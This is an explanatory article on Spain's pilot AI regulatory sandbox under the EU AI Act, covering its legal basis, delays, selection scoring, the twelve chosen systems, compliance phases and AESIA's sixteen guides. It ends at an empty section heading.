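# Spain's AI regulatory sandbox, the first pilot for the EU AI Act

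## What the sandbox was and how it came about

Spain's AI regulatory sandbox was a government pilot in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems practised complying with the European Union's AI Act before its rules for high-risk systems applied. The Spanish government and the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the plan in Brussels in June 2022. Royal Decree 817/2023 gave the pilot a legal basis in November 2023. The government provisionally chose twelve systems in April 2025, and eleven had finished by the closing event on 12 June 2026. The main product was to be written guidance. The government hoped to learn what the law's requirements mean in practice by applying them to a small number of real systems, and to share the lessons with other companies, especially small ones.

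### The law it rehearsed

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted it in June 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse for it in unrelated settings. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet a list of requirements. Systems such as chatbots have lighter disclosure duties, which ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face few specific obligations, and separate rules cover general-purpose models.

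A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check under EU product law before sale, as with many medical devices. It also counts as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. Spain's ministry for digital transformation (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2024) gave these examples of high-risk uses: the assessment of creditworthiness, law enforcement, border control, the administration of justice and biometric identification.

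The Spanish pilot dealt with the requirements for high-risk systems. A high-risk system needs a process for managing its risks, training data of adequate quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear instructions and a design that lets people oversee it. It also needs suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of this work falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank that runs a credit-scoring tool bought from a software firm. The Spanish decree, which is older than the Act's final wording, uses the term "user" instead of "deployer".

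A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which companies develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision. Some sandboxes suspend rules during the test, while others offer only advice and oversight. The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) emphasized contact between authorities and AI developers, who would work out together how to put the future law into practice.

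### From the Brussels launch to the closing event

The launch took place on 27 June 2022 at the Commission's headquarters. CEN and CENELEC (2022), two European standards organisations that had a speaker on one of the panels, reported that Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, and Nadia Calviño, then Spain's first deputy prime minister, opened the event remotely. The European Commission said tests would begin in October 2022 and the results would come out in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council. Other member states could follow the pilot or join it, and the Commission raised the possibility of a pan-European sandbox.

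The pilot still had no legal basis in October 2022, when the tests should have started. The government later issued a decree under Article 16 of Law 28/2022, a statute of 21 December 2022 to promote start-ups (preamble to *Real Decreto 817/2023*, published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, 2023). The draft decree followed the statute in May 2023 (client note by the law firm ECIJA, *Inteligencia Artificial*, 30 May 2023). The consumer federation CECU (2023) commented on the draft, and the competition authority, the CNMC, reported on it. By 11 October 2023 the government had opened pre-registration for companies and experts, although the decree was still a draft (ECIJA, *El Gobierno abre el proceso de prerregistro*, 2023).

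The cabinet approved the decree on 7 November 2023, the BOE published it on 9 November, and it entered into force the next day. Spain had a caretaker government at the time, and the preamble cites the legal provision that limits such a government to ordinary business except in cases of urgency or general interest. According to ESMARTCITY (2023), a Spanish trade publication, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act.

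SEDIA, the ministry's secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI, invited applications thirteen months later, on 20 December 2024, as the minister had promised at a hearing that October. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced up to twelve places and a one-year project. In *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), dated 3 April 2025, the ministry named twelve systems, chosen from 44 applications using the scoring scheme in the call, and promised a first meeting that month. The closing event took place about fourteen months later. The secretary of state, María González Veracruz, presented diplomas there for the eleven systems that had completed the programme, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

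Compared with the 2022 plan, the work with companies started about two and a half years late, and the pilot ended about two and a half years after its results should have been public. The ministry did not explain the delay or mention the earlier timetable in any of these three announcements, but the dates suggest some reasons. The enabling statute and the decree both came after the planned start, so the original schedule was unrealistic from the beginning. The gap between the decree and the call is harder to explain. During those months the EU completed the AI Act, and SEDIA moved from the economics ministry to the new ministry for digital transformation. The ministry may well have waited for the final Act so that participants could prepare for the real law instead of a draft, but this is an inference.

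The delay also meant that the pilot's results came too late to inform the negotiations over the AI Act, which were still under way in 2023. By 2026 the EU's legislators had settled the text, so the results could only help with applying it.

### Who ran it and who paid

The decree made SEDIA the "competent body" for the sandbox. SEDIA issued the calls, chose the participants, supervised their work and could end their participation. Its subdirectorate general for AI and enabling digital technologies assessed the applications with help from SEDIA's data office.

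AESIA, the Spanish agency for supervising AI, was very new and had a supporting role. Parliament had authorised its creation in the budget law for 2022, but the government approved its statute only in August 2023, with BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). AESIA published the 16 guides that came out of the pilot and presented the follow-up plans at the closing event.

The Commission presented the pilot together with Spain, but SEDIA alone handled admission and assessment. The decree allowed the Commission to take part in the regular progress meetings and to receive the resulting documents. From 2025, its AI Office, the department that builds up the EU's expertise on AI and helps to apply the Act, represented the Commission. The ministry announced that the AI Office would accompany SEDIA at the first meeting, and a representative of the office spoke at the last.

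In June 2022, the European Commission put the sandbox's overall budget at about 4.3 million euros for about three years. The money was to come from the EU's post-pandemic recovery funds, through the part of Spain's recovery plan that pays for its national AI strategy. ESMARTCITY gave the same budget figure in its report on the launch.

The decree is compatible with recovery funding, although its first additional provision (BOE, 2023) restricts the pilot to the means SEDIA already had. Such a clause normally means that a decree brings no new appropriation, and recovery money already assigned to SEDIA could count among its existing means. The preamble also places the sandbox under the same component of the recovery plan that the Commission had named. The 4.3 million is an estimate made before the project started, not its actual cost. The project then ran years late, and the ministry gave no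 figure for spending when it closed the pilot.

The decree ruled out any payment to participants, in cash or in kind, and the independent experts who advised them also worked unpaid.

### A sandbox with no rule to waive

Companies in the sandbox volunteered to meet obligations that they did not yet have. When the government signed the decree, the AI Act was a proposal and bound nobody. When the participants began work in 2025, the Act existed, but its requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply; the minister, Óscar López, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Despite its name, the sandbox was not meant to relax the usual rules, and Spain could not have released companies from requirements that did not yet apply.

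The decree also did not loosen any law that did apply. According to the BOE text, a product that needed approval under sector legislation, such as a medical device not yet on the market, still had to pass its ordinary conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the law before sale. The self-assessment that participants carried out in the pilot could not replace this procedure and had no effect outside the sandbox. The decree did not change the powers of any other public authority.

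Participants also had to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and related Spanish laws, and they acknowledged that duty by accepting a place. The sandbox could bring them under closer scrutiny than usual, because the BOE text allowed SEDIA to invite supervisory authorities as observers, who would warn when a participant's conduct might break the law. Participants had to report serious incidents. If a sector law covered the system, SEDIA had to pass the report to the responsible authority, which remained free to act on it.

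Under Article 17 of the decree, participants remained liable to anyone harmed by the use of their system in the sandbox, but only if the harm came from a breach of the rules or from fault, negligence or intent. Any other law on damages still applied. The state took on none of the risk, and a participant that withdrew, or that SEDIA removed after a serious incident, had no right to compensation.

Participants received training, draft technical guides, advice on their own system and access to the panel of experts. At the end they received a certificate of participation and a report on their results. In the preamble the government argued that none of this gave them a competitive advantage, because the resulting guides would be open to everyone. This argument is only partly convincing, because other companies could read the guides but did not get months of individual advice from the authority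 in charge. In December 2024 the ministry itself also advertised the "added value" that verification would give a system before it went on the market.

Spain's earlier financial sandbox, which the law firm Garrigues traces to Law 7/2020, lets a firm test a product with customers outside the ordinary legislation on financial services, under a protocol it agrees with the supervisor. Companies in the AI sandbox, by contrast, kept all their existing obligations and took on extra ones for the length of the test.

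### The reference text and the expiry of the decree

The AI Act was still being negotiated in 2023, so the government had to choose among three versions for the pilot: the Commission's proposal, the Council's amended version and the Parliament's. It chose the Council position of 25 November 2022, which the preamble in the BOE names as the reference. The annexes adopt that version's list of high-risk uses, so that applicants could see which systems qualified. The government expected the text to change, and Annex I allowed for updates during the negotiations. No participant had to work from the draft, because the call of December 2024 replaced it with the adopted Act.

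The decree's final provision, in the BOE text, also limits it to a maximum of 36 months from its entry into force, or until the AI Act becomes applicable in Spain. The second condition is unclear because the Act applies in stages and the decree does not specify which stage counts. The 36 months began on 10 November 2023 and ended on 10 November 2026, so the decree has lapsed under its own terms. It has no renewal clause, and the ministry announced no extension when it closed the pilot.

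Nothing has replaced it. The government had prepared a successor, an AI bill that it approved on 26 May 2026 and that appeared in the parliamentary gazette on 12 June, the day of the closing event. The bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), would have named Spain's AI supervisors, set penalties and governed the national sandboxes that the AI Act provides for. AESIA's plans for new calls depended on it. On 5 October, however, the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November, and parliament was dissolved. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals then in progress, all of which lapse unless they are reintroduced in the new parliament. González Senosiain's *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026) confirmed that the AI bill was among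 them, and Público's *La IA irrumpe en la campaña del 29N sin una ley estatal* described an election campaign without a national AI law.

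## How the participating systems were chosen

SEDIA filled the twelve places in the sandbox from 44 applications, under rules set partly in the decree and partly in the call.

### Who could apply

The applicant had to be the system's provider and hold the intellectual property rights in it. Companies, public administrations and other public bodies could apply if they were resident or established in Spain, according to *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), the ministry's slides from an information day in January. A company from another EU country needed some connection to a company resident in Spain. Providers could bring in deployers and development partners, who were admitted only if the provider was.

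Each application covered a single high-risk system and had to involve between one and five small firms or start-ups. A large provider could take part, but only with smaller partners. The system had to be on the market or in service already, or else have reached level 6 on the technology readiness scale. This scale runs from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a product proven in use, and level 6 is roughly a prototype that works in a realistic setting. According to the ministry's web page on the call, it set this condition because the last stage of the pilot concerned monitoring systems after their release.

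The call accepted systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act and systems covered by EU law on machinery, medical devices or in vitro diagnostic devices (which test samples such as blood). It left out other regulated products that the Act covers, such as toys and lifts. The decree also excluded systems that were for military, defence or national security purposes or that involved practices the AI Act would ban.

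Royal Decree 817/2023 admitted high-risk AI systems, general-purpose AI systems and foundation models (large models on which developers build other products), but the call accepted only high-risk systems. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, had observed in its *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023) that most of the coming requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, although the draft decree seemed to make all three categories equally eligible.

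### How the scoring worked

SEDIA scored applications out of 100, with minimums for two of the seven criteria and for the total.

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation or technological complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
| Alignment with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | none |
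| Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | none |
| Type of entities taking part | 25 | none |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Applications that met all the minimum requirements competed within their own sector, and SEDIA chose the best two in each. The slides list nine sectors: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to services, law and justice, migration, machinery, and medical devices.

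Two hypothetical applications show the effect of these rules. The first gets 9 points for innovation and full marks for everything else, a total of 89. SEDIA has to reject it because the minimum for innovation is 10. The second gets 10 points for innovation, 15 for impact, 25 for the type of entities, and nothing for the other four criteria. Its total is exactly 50, so it meets every minimum, and it wins a place if no more than one system in its sector ranks higher.

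The real results were less extreme but followed the same pattern. In the final decision of 24 April, the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a medical system called AItheroscope scored almost 60 points but failed on innovation. A tool that matches freelancers with projects won a place with 53.98 because only one employment system scored higher. The Galician health service's generative AI tool for searching medical records scored 67.47, higher than four of the systems that won places, but it came third among the medical devices and did not get a place.

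Impact and type of entity made up 55 of the 100 points, which favoured systems with a clear public or business benefit and applications that brought small firms, deployers and partners together. Explainability and digital rights together counted for 10 points, and an application could succeed with zero on both. No criterion measured how much harm a system could do or how difficult it would be to apply the law to it. This is a surprising omission for a pilot meant to find out what the requirements mean in practice, although the places for each sector partly compensated by forcing variety.

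### The twelve systems

SEDIA set aside three of the 44 applications before scoring, according to the *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) of 6 March. Two were duplicates, and the third came from the national institute that trains civil servants, which did not qualify as a provider. SEDIA then rejected nine of the remaining 41 without scoring them because their documents did not show that the system was high-risk. Eleven more fell below at least one required minimum, which left 21 systems for twelve places.

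| Sector | Provider | System and use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Credit scoring from a person's bank transactions | 77.00 |
| Essential services | FCITICG, a Galician research foundation | Processing of transcribed emergency communications at Galicia's 112 centre | 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Age check for buyers at vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | BioSurveillance, facial recognition in crowds | 72.13 |
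| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs by how well their CVs fit the vacancy | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matching of freelancers with company projects | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | GuardianMobility AI, detection of incidents in transport infrastructure | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution | 71.08 |
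| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Assistant that answers operators' questions about standard instructions | 63.33 |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitoring of patients through automated phone calls | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bitbrain | CL@UDIA, treatment and prevention of sleep problems with data from wearables | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | MoGIA-MetCare, estimates of a person's risk of metabolic disease | 60.45 |

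Five sectors filled both their places and machinery had only Airbus, so eleven places were taken. SEDIA gave the twelfth to Made of Genes to add variety, because its field, in vitro diagnostics, is governed by a separate EU regulation. Counting partners, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital expected up to 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups at the first meeting, with one French organisation among the participants.

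No system on the list comes from education, law enforcement and justice, or migration, mainly because there were too few suitable applications. Only five of the 41 applications came from these fields, compared with 14 for medical products. Three of the five did not show that their systems were high-risk, and the other two scored below 40. The pilot therefore could not test, for example, how a judge or an asylum officer would oversee such a system, even though an error in these uses can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in the country.

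The final decision did not change the provisional list, which SEDIA had published on 3 April as the *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria para el acceso al entorno controlado* (2025). Two rejected applicants objected, the care company Ubikare and the firm Findspo, which had entered a migration system. SEDIA dismissed both objections.

Eleven of the twelve systems completed the programme. Neither the identity of the twelfth nor the reason it did not finish is public. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital gave the two figures without comment when it announced the end of the pilot. The provider may have withdrawn, SEDIA may have removed it, or the work may have been incomplete. SecurityWorldMarket's *Herta claims a strategic milestone for European biometrics* (2026) reported in July that Herta had completed the programme, so the twelfth system was not Herta's. In August the Ministerio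 para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) described the sandbox as twelve systems from twelve Spanish companies. This description does not mention that one system did not finish, and it counts a research foundation as a company.

### Three tests of the high-risk category

SEDIA published a sector and a score for each chosen system, but no legal analysis of why it counted as high-risk. The reason is clear for a credit-scoring tool or a program that ranks job applicants, because Annex III lists both uses. It is less obvious for three other systems.

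The Airbus assistant is the hardest to fit into the category. It is a web application in which the operator selects a document of standard instructions and asks questions about it, which Google's general-purpose model, Gemini, answers. SEDIA filed it under machinery. To be high-risk there, it would have to be a machine that needs an outside check before sale, or a safety component of such a machine. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. A wrong answer about how to run a machine could do that, so the assistant arguably qualifies as a safety component. But the same reasoning would cover almost any searchable manual, and it leaves open whether the machine needs an outside check. SEDIA did apply some test here, since it rejected two other machinery applications as not shown to be high-risk, but its reason for accepting Airbus is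 not on record.

General-purpose models could not enter the call on their own, but one took part as a component of a product from another company, Airbus. As the product's provider, Airbus did the compliance work.

Veridas's age check, which is meant to stop vending machines from selling tobacco to minors, is labelled high-risk under biometrics. The label is plausible, but a company with a similar product could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Annex III's biometrics category covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive or protected characteristics, but not checks that merely confirm a person's claimed identity. An age check does not have to identify the buyer, but if it estimates age from a face, it could count as sorting by a protected characteristic, because EU law prohibits age discrimination. Veridas could reply that the check is only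 an accessory to a sale, and the Act's definition of biometric sorting leaves out some functions of that kind. The Act also lets providers argue that a listed system performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk.

For Herta's BioSurveillance, the doubt is whether some uses are prohibited altogether. The ministry described it as video surveillance that identifies many people at once in crowded and fast-changing places. Remote identification of this kind is clearly high-risk where the law allows it. The AI Act bans its real-time use by police in publicly accessible spaces, apart from a few exceptions such as the search for missing persons or the prevention of a terrorist attack. The sandbox admitted the software as a product, but whether its use is high-risk or illegal depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose.

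### The objection that Spain might test banned systems

In May 2023, the consumer federation CECU warned that Spain could end up testing systems that the final law would prohibit a few months later. Two committees of the European Parliament had just voted to ban some of the uses that the draft decree, following the Council, listed as high-risk. CECU named systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime and systems that police use to detect emotions. It also feared that the draft's exclusions covered only real-time identification by police, which would allow private bodies to test facial recognition in public places.

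The call switched to the adopted Act, which removed the risk that a practice would be accepted as high-risk during selection and later turn out to be banned. The Act's prohibitions had already applied since 2 February 2025, two months before SEDIA chose the participants. None of the twelve systems predicts crime or recognises emotions for the police.

CECU also argued, more fundamentally, that systems like these should not be legal at all. The adopted Act bans only some of them. It prohibits crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits, and classifies other assessments of this kind as high-risk. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, but not in police work. Its ban on real-time facial recognition covers law enforcement but not private operators, who remain subject to data protection law. Admitting Herta to the sandbox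 was therefore consistent with the Act, but close to what CECU had feared.

The adopted Act is closer to CECU's position on two smaller points. CECU had criticised the draft for leaving out insurance and for exempting some systems because the company behind them was small. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and its entry on credit scoring has no exemption for small firms. CECU also wanted a public comment period on applications, but only interested parties could respond to the provisional list, and they had ten working days to do so.

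### Access and competitive advantage

In its review of the draft decree, Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, said participants would gain an advantage over competitors because their products would be better prepared when the law took effect. It pointed out that companies joined voluntarily and at their own expense, so they must expect some benefit. It expected this advantage even though the sandbox waived no rules, which made it "sui generis" among the Spanish sandboxes the CNMC had reviewed. The government's impact assessment had found no significant effect on competition, because few companies would take part and everyone would see the results. The decree's preamble took the same position.

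Publication answers one of the CNMC's concerns, that participants would learn things their competitors could not. But the CNMC's second condition was enough places for all or nearly all the companies that wanted one, and the pilot fell far short of that. Nine systems met every minimum but got no place, including Banco de Sabadell's model for identifying customers in financial difficulty. SEDIA had a practical reason for the limit, because more places would have meant less individual advice for each participant.

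SEDIA followed only some of the CNMC's advice on access. The CNMC had found the draft's selection criteria too discretionary and noted that they had no weights, and the call added weights and minimums. The CNMC had also advised against favouring applicants because of their size or public ownership. The call still gave a quarter of the points for the type of entity, and the slides listed small firms and start-ups as the first examples. This preference was deliberate, and defensible in a scheme meant mainly to help small companies.

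The CNMC also saw no good reason to require a base in Spain, since the AI Act would apply across the EU, or to limit each provider to one system. Both rules remained, and the one-system limit was the official reason for rejecting another Herta product, BioObserver, which had scored 60.99.

Of the changes in the final decree, the new expiry date turned out to matter most. The CNMC understood the draft to mean that the decree would expire once the AI Act entered into force, and warned that projects might end abruptly. The government instead tied the expiry to the date the Act becomes applicable. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so under the earlier wording the sandbox would have lapsed four months before SEDIA invited applications.

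## What participants had to do and the guides that resulted

The selected providers had about a year to make one system meet the requirements for high-risk AI, check their own work and defend the result before SEDIA. The decree set the requirements and the rules for passing or failing, and SEDIA added a timetable when it opened the call for applications.

### The requirements and their guides

Article 11 of the decree, which the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital proposed, lists eight requirements. AESIA later published guides on the same subjects. The right-hand column follows the list in AESIA's manual for its compliance checklists, in the version dated 10 December (AESIA, 2025).

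| Requirement in Article 11 | What the provider needed | Subject of the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A documented process for managing the system's risks, kept up to date | Risk management |
| Data quality | Training, validation and test data that met criteria based on SEDIA's instructions | Data and data governance |
| Technical documentation | A file on the system's purpose, design and testing, updated during the pilot | Technical documentation |
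| Automatic logs | Records of events throughout the system's life, which the participant kept | Logs |
| Transparency | Output that deployers could interpret, without discriminatory bias | Transparency |
| Instructions for use | Concise, complete and understandable instructions in electronic form | Transparency |
| Human oversight | Interfaces that let people supervise the system while it runs | Human oversight |
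| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | A level that suits the system's purpose and stays consistent over its life | One guide for each |

Transparency and instructions share a guide because the AI Act covers both in one article. AESIA's checklists also cover quality management, post-market monitoring and serious incidents, duties that appear elsewhere in the decree.

The technical documentation required the most detail. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the provider would have to describe where the training data came from, how people labelled the data, what the algorithm optimises and which design trade-offs the developers made. The provider would also have to state the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people and attach test reports, dated and signed by those responsible.

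The decree allowed participants to address fewer than all eight requirements. SEDIA and each participant agreed in the adaptation plan which ones the system would address, so a diploma does not by itself show that a system met all eight.

### The five planned phases

SEDIA planned 12 to 13 months of work in five phases, according to January 2025 slides from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública.

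Training came first. SEDIA planned a lesson on each guide, by video or in person, and the independent experts were to give masterclasses that could continue during the later phases.

In the diagnosis phase, each provider compared its system with the requirements and recorded the gaps. It then wrote an adaptation plan with weekly goals, an effort estimate, the people assigned and a calendar. Deployers and development partners helped with the plan, and the participants committed to carrying it out.

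During implementation, providers changed their AI systems in short development cycles, and deployers tested the successive versions. The companies did this work on their own computer systems, and the decree required all personal data to stay there. SEDIA was to keep in constant contact with the participants and hold meetings, normally monthly, where they could all learn from one another.

In the fourth phase, the self-assessment, the provider checked its system against each guide, declared that it complied and submitted the documents to SEDIA and AESIA for review. The plan also included a simulated conformity assessment with AESIA or other bodies.

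In the last step, post-market monitoring, the provider had to plan how it would collect data on the system in use and check that it still met the requirements. SEDIA would review the plan for possible risks before the provider carried it out. If the system was already on the market, the provider could limit the monitoring to one or a few deployers.

### Passing, failing and expulsion

SEDIA first examined the provider's documents, mainly those on quality management, the technical file and the monitoring plan. If they were satisfactory, the provider then presented its self-assessment in person and justified its conclusions. Otherwise, the provider had three months to correct the problems, and SEDIA could demand specific tests to verify the provider's conclusions. A provider that still fell short after that had to leave the sandbox.

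Article 25 of the decree gave SEDIA several other grounds for ending a participant's tests:

- breach of the decree, the call or the terms of admission
- loss of eligibility
- failure to supply information
- failure to commit the resources agreed in the plan
- serious incidents or malfunctions
- a risk that the application had not foreseen

SEDIA had to hear the participant and give a reasoned decision within fifteen working days. When a provider left, its deployer had to leave too, and SEDIA could offer the place to the next applicant.

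The last ground on the list is odd for a pilot, because finding unforeseen risks is a good reason to run tests. SEDIA did not have to use the power, but a cautious company might still have hesitated to report such a risk.

After implementing the requirements, providers also had to write a gender-impact report assessing how the changes had affected the reduction of the gender gap. Whether a system works equally well for women and men was a separate question that belonged in the technical documentation. For some systems, such as the cybersecurity tool for electricity distribution, it is hard to see what the report could have contained. The January slides do not list the report among the tasks.

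### What is known to have happened

The official accounts confirm the outline of the plan but few of its details. By December 2025, the participants had analysed their obligations and worked on adapting their systems with help from the experts, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). The ministry named four authorities involved: AESIA, the data protection agency (AEPD), the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency.

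Participants also went through simulated conformity assessments, according to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). AESIA said the subjects tested included risks, data traceability, human oversight, robustness, demographic bias and error rates. It described the sandbox as a place to test a system "under real conditions", but in the checklist manual it called the sandbox a theoretical test environment centred on training and advice. The manual's description fits the plan better, since most of the planned work was analysis, documentation and changes to the software.

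When the pilot closed in June 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital described three phases instead of the planned five: training and advice, analysis and adaptation, and support for compliance. The first four planned phases fit fairly easily into these three. The fifth, post-market monitoring, does not appear, so it is unclear whether any provider carried out its monitoring plan. The providers may have only written their plans, or the ministry may have left the phase out of a short announcement.

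The English version, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), calls the third phase "verification of compliance", which is stronger than "support" because it implies that somebody checked the results. The Spanish wording is safer to rely on, because the English text reads like a machine translation and garbles the number of applicants.

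None of these announcements includes results for any system. They also do not include error rates, the number of gaps that the diagnosis found or the number of providers that needed the extra three months.

### What the self-assessment could establish

The self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox, so a provider that passed would still have to go through the real conformity assessment. It could, however, reuse much of the paperwork.

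The self-assessment was also a poor measure of how well a system works, because two tools with very different error rates could both pass. Article 11 required a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose but set no number. The sandbox checked whether the provider had chosen suitable measures, tested the tool, documented the results and told deployers about its limits. To judge an applicant-ranking tool's performance, an evaluator would run it on a common set of applications and compare its rankings with those of competing tools or human recruiters.

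In its comments on the draft decree, CECU opposed self-assessment in both the pilot and the AI Act, but welcomed the rule that products under sector legislation would still need their separate assessment. The government kept both self-assessment and that rule.

CECU's objection is a stronger criticism of the Act than of the sandbox. For most of the uses in Annex III, the Act lets providers assess themselves without an outside body, so a pilot that required an independent audit instead would not have tested the Act's own procedure. SEDIA also reviewed the documents, a check that many providers will not face before they sell a system. But SEDIA had trained and advised the companies it was reviewing, and it had an interest in the pilot's success.

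### Fundamental rights and personal data

CECU also asked the government to add a fundamental-rights impact assessment to Article 11. This is a study, done before a system is used, of whom the system could affect and which of their rights it could harm. The Council's draft of the AI Act did not require one, but the version that two committees of the European Parliament had just approved did. CECU saw the pilot as a chance for Spain to try out the assessment.

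The government did not add a fundamental rights impact assessment to the final decree. The decree does require providers to identify sources of risk to fundamental rights in their technical documentation, but this covers the system in general, while an impact assessment covers a particular use. The omission matters because the adopted Act requires the assessment from certain deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring. A bank using Dedomena's credit-scoring system would have to carry one out, and Galicia's 112 emergency centre probably would too if its system is high-risk. None of AESIA's twelve checklists covers this duty.

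CECU wanted to delete the word "sufficiently" from the requirement that a system be sufficiently transparent to its users. The final decree kept the word but added that the system should avoid discriminatory bias. CECU had also complained that the draft gave the expert group no part in writing the guides. The final decree gave the experts a role in improving them. The government did not adopt CECU's request for representatives of consumers and vulnerable groups.

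The data protection agency, the AEPD, also reported on the draft. The decree's preamble lists this report without describing its content, so the text does not show which provisions, if any, the agency influenced. In the final version, applicants whose systems process personal data had to sign a declaration that they complied with data protection law. SEDIA could ask them for evidence, including a record of their data processing, an analysis of the risks to people's rights, and a data protection impact assessment or a justification for not having made one. These documents cover part of what CECU wanted, but only for the processing of personal data. A fundamental-rights assessment would also have to cover, for example, whether people can challenge a decision.

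### The 16 guides

The ministry announced the guides on 11 December 2025. The set consists of two introductory guides, thirteen technical guides and the checklist manual. AESIA's *Resources for using AI* (2025) provides the checklists and some examples in a separate file. The guides are modular, with different levels of detail, so that companies can choose what suits them.

Under the decree, participants received preliminary versions of the guides, applied them to their systems and told SEDIA what to improve. SEDIA could send out revised versions during the pilot and would publish the final ones. AESIA says that the participants, technical consultants, the expert group and the authorities likely to supervise compliance with the Act helped develop the guides.

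According to the manual, SEDIA learned from this process that companies might already use measures that were missing from the guides but satisfied the law equally well. The checklists therefore have a section where companies can propose their own measures.

The guides are not binding, and following them does not prove compliance. They are meant to fill the gap until harmonised standards are ready. Once the Commission has cited these European technical standards, companies that follow them are presumed to comply. AESIA expects the standards to define what a company must achieve, while the guides explain in more detail how to achieve it. It took the measures in the guides from good practice in the software industry and promises to update the guides as standards appear. It also plans to revise them after the EU adopts the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including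 the AI Act, that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

The guides came out about eight months into the pilot and six months before it closed. The ministry said in December that they already contained the pilot's conclusions, but they could only cover the work done by then. Anything the participants learned later would have to go into a revised edition.

### One requirement, from law to evidence

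Each checklist is an Excel workbook with nine sheets. Five explain the law and the recommended measures, and the provider fills in the other four. The manual uses transparency as its example, and the same steps work for a hypothetical tool that scores how well each job applicant fits a vacancy.

The legal text requires that employers be able to interpret the tool's output. The workbook divides the article into its provisions, lists measures from the guide that could satisfy each one, and adds questions to help the provider judge whether it already has those measures. For example, one measure might be to show employers which parts of a CV raised or lowered the score, and another might be to warn them when an unusual CV makes the score unreliable.

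For each pairing of a measure with a provision, the provider enters how difficult the measure seems (high, medium or low) and how far along the measure is. The workbook then fills in the next step.

| Level | State of the measure | Step in the adaptation plan |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Neither documented nor implemented | Document and implement |
| L2 | Documentation under way, not implemented | Document and implement |
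| L3 | Documented, not implemented | Implement |
| L4 | Documented, implementation under way | Implement |
| L5 | Documented and implemented | None, adaptation complete |
| L6 | Implemented, not documented | Document |
| L7 | Implemented, documentation under way | Document |
| L8 | Not necessary for this system | None |

If the tool already shows the reasons for a score but nobody has documented how this works, the provider selects L6 and has to write the documentation. If the developers have specified the warning but not built it, the provider selects L3 and has to implement it. The provider then adds deadlines and estimates of effort to complete the transparency part of its adaptation plan.

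Carrying out the plan produces the evidence. For this tool, the evidence could include the new instructions for employers, the design description of the explanations and a signed report of a test in which recruiters tried to interpret the scores. The provider would put these in the technical documentation and rely on them when presenting its self-assessment to SEDIA.

A provider that prefers a different measure describes it in a separate file and links it to the relevant provisions. In the sandbox, SEDIA then accepted or rejected the proposal, after consulting outside experts if necessary. Companies outside the sandbox can use the same workbook, but SEDIA does not review their proposals.

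The method is practical, especially for a small firm that does not know where to start. Its main weakness is that the levels record whether a measure exists, not whether it works. An explanation that recruiters routinely misunderstand could still reach L5. The provider also decides for itself whether a measure is unnecessary, and rating it L8 removes it from the plan at once. The manual describes SEDIA's review of measures that companies add, but no equivalent check at this stage on measures they leave out.

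### Confidentiality and the missing conclusions

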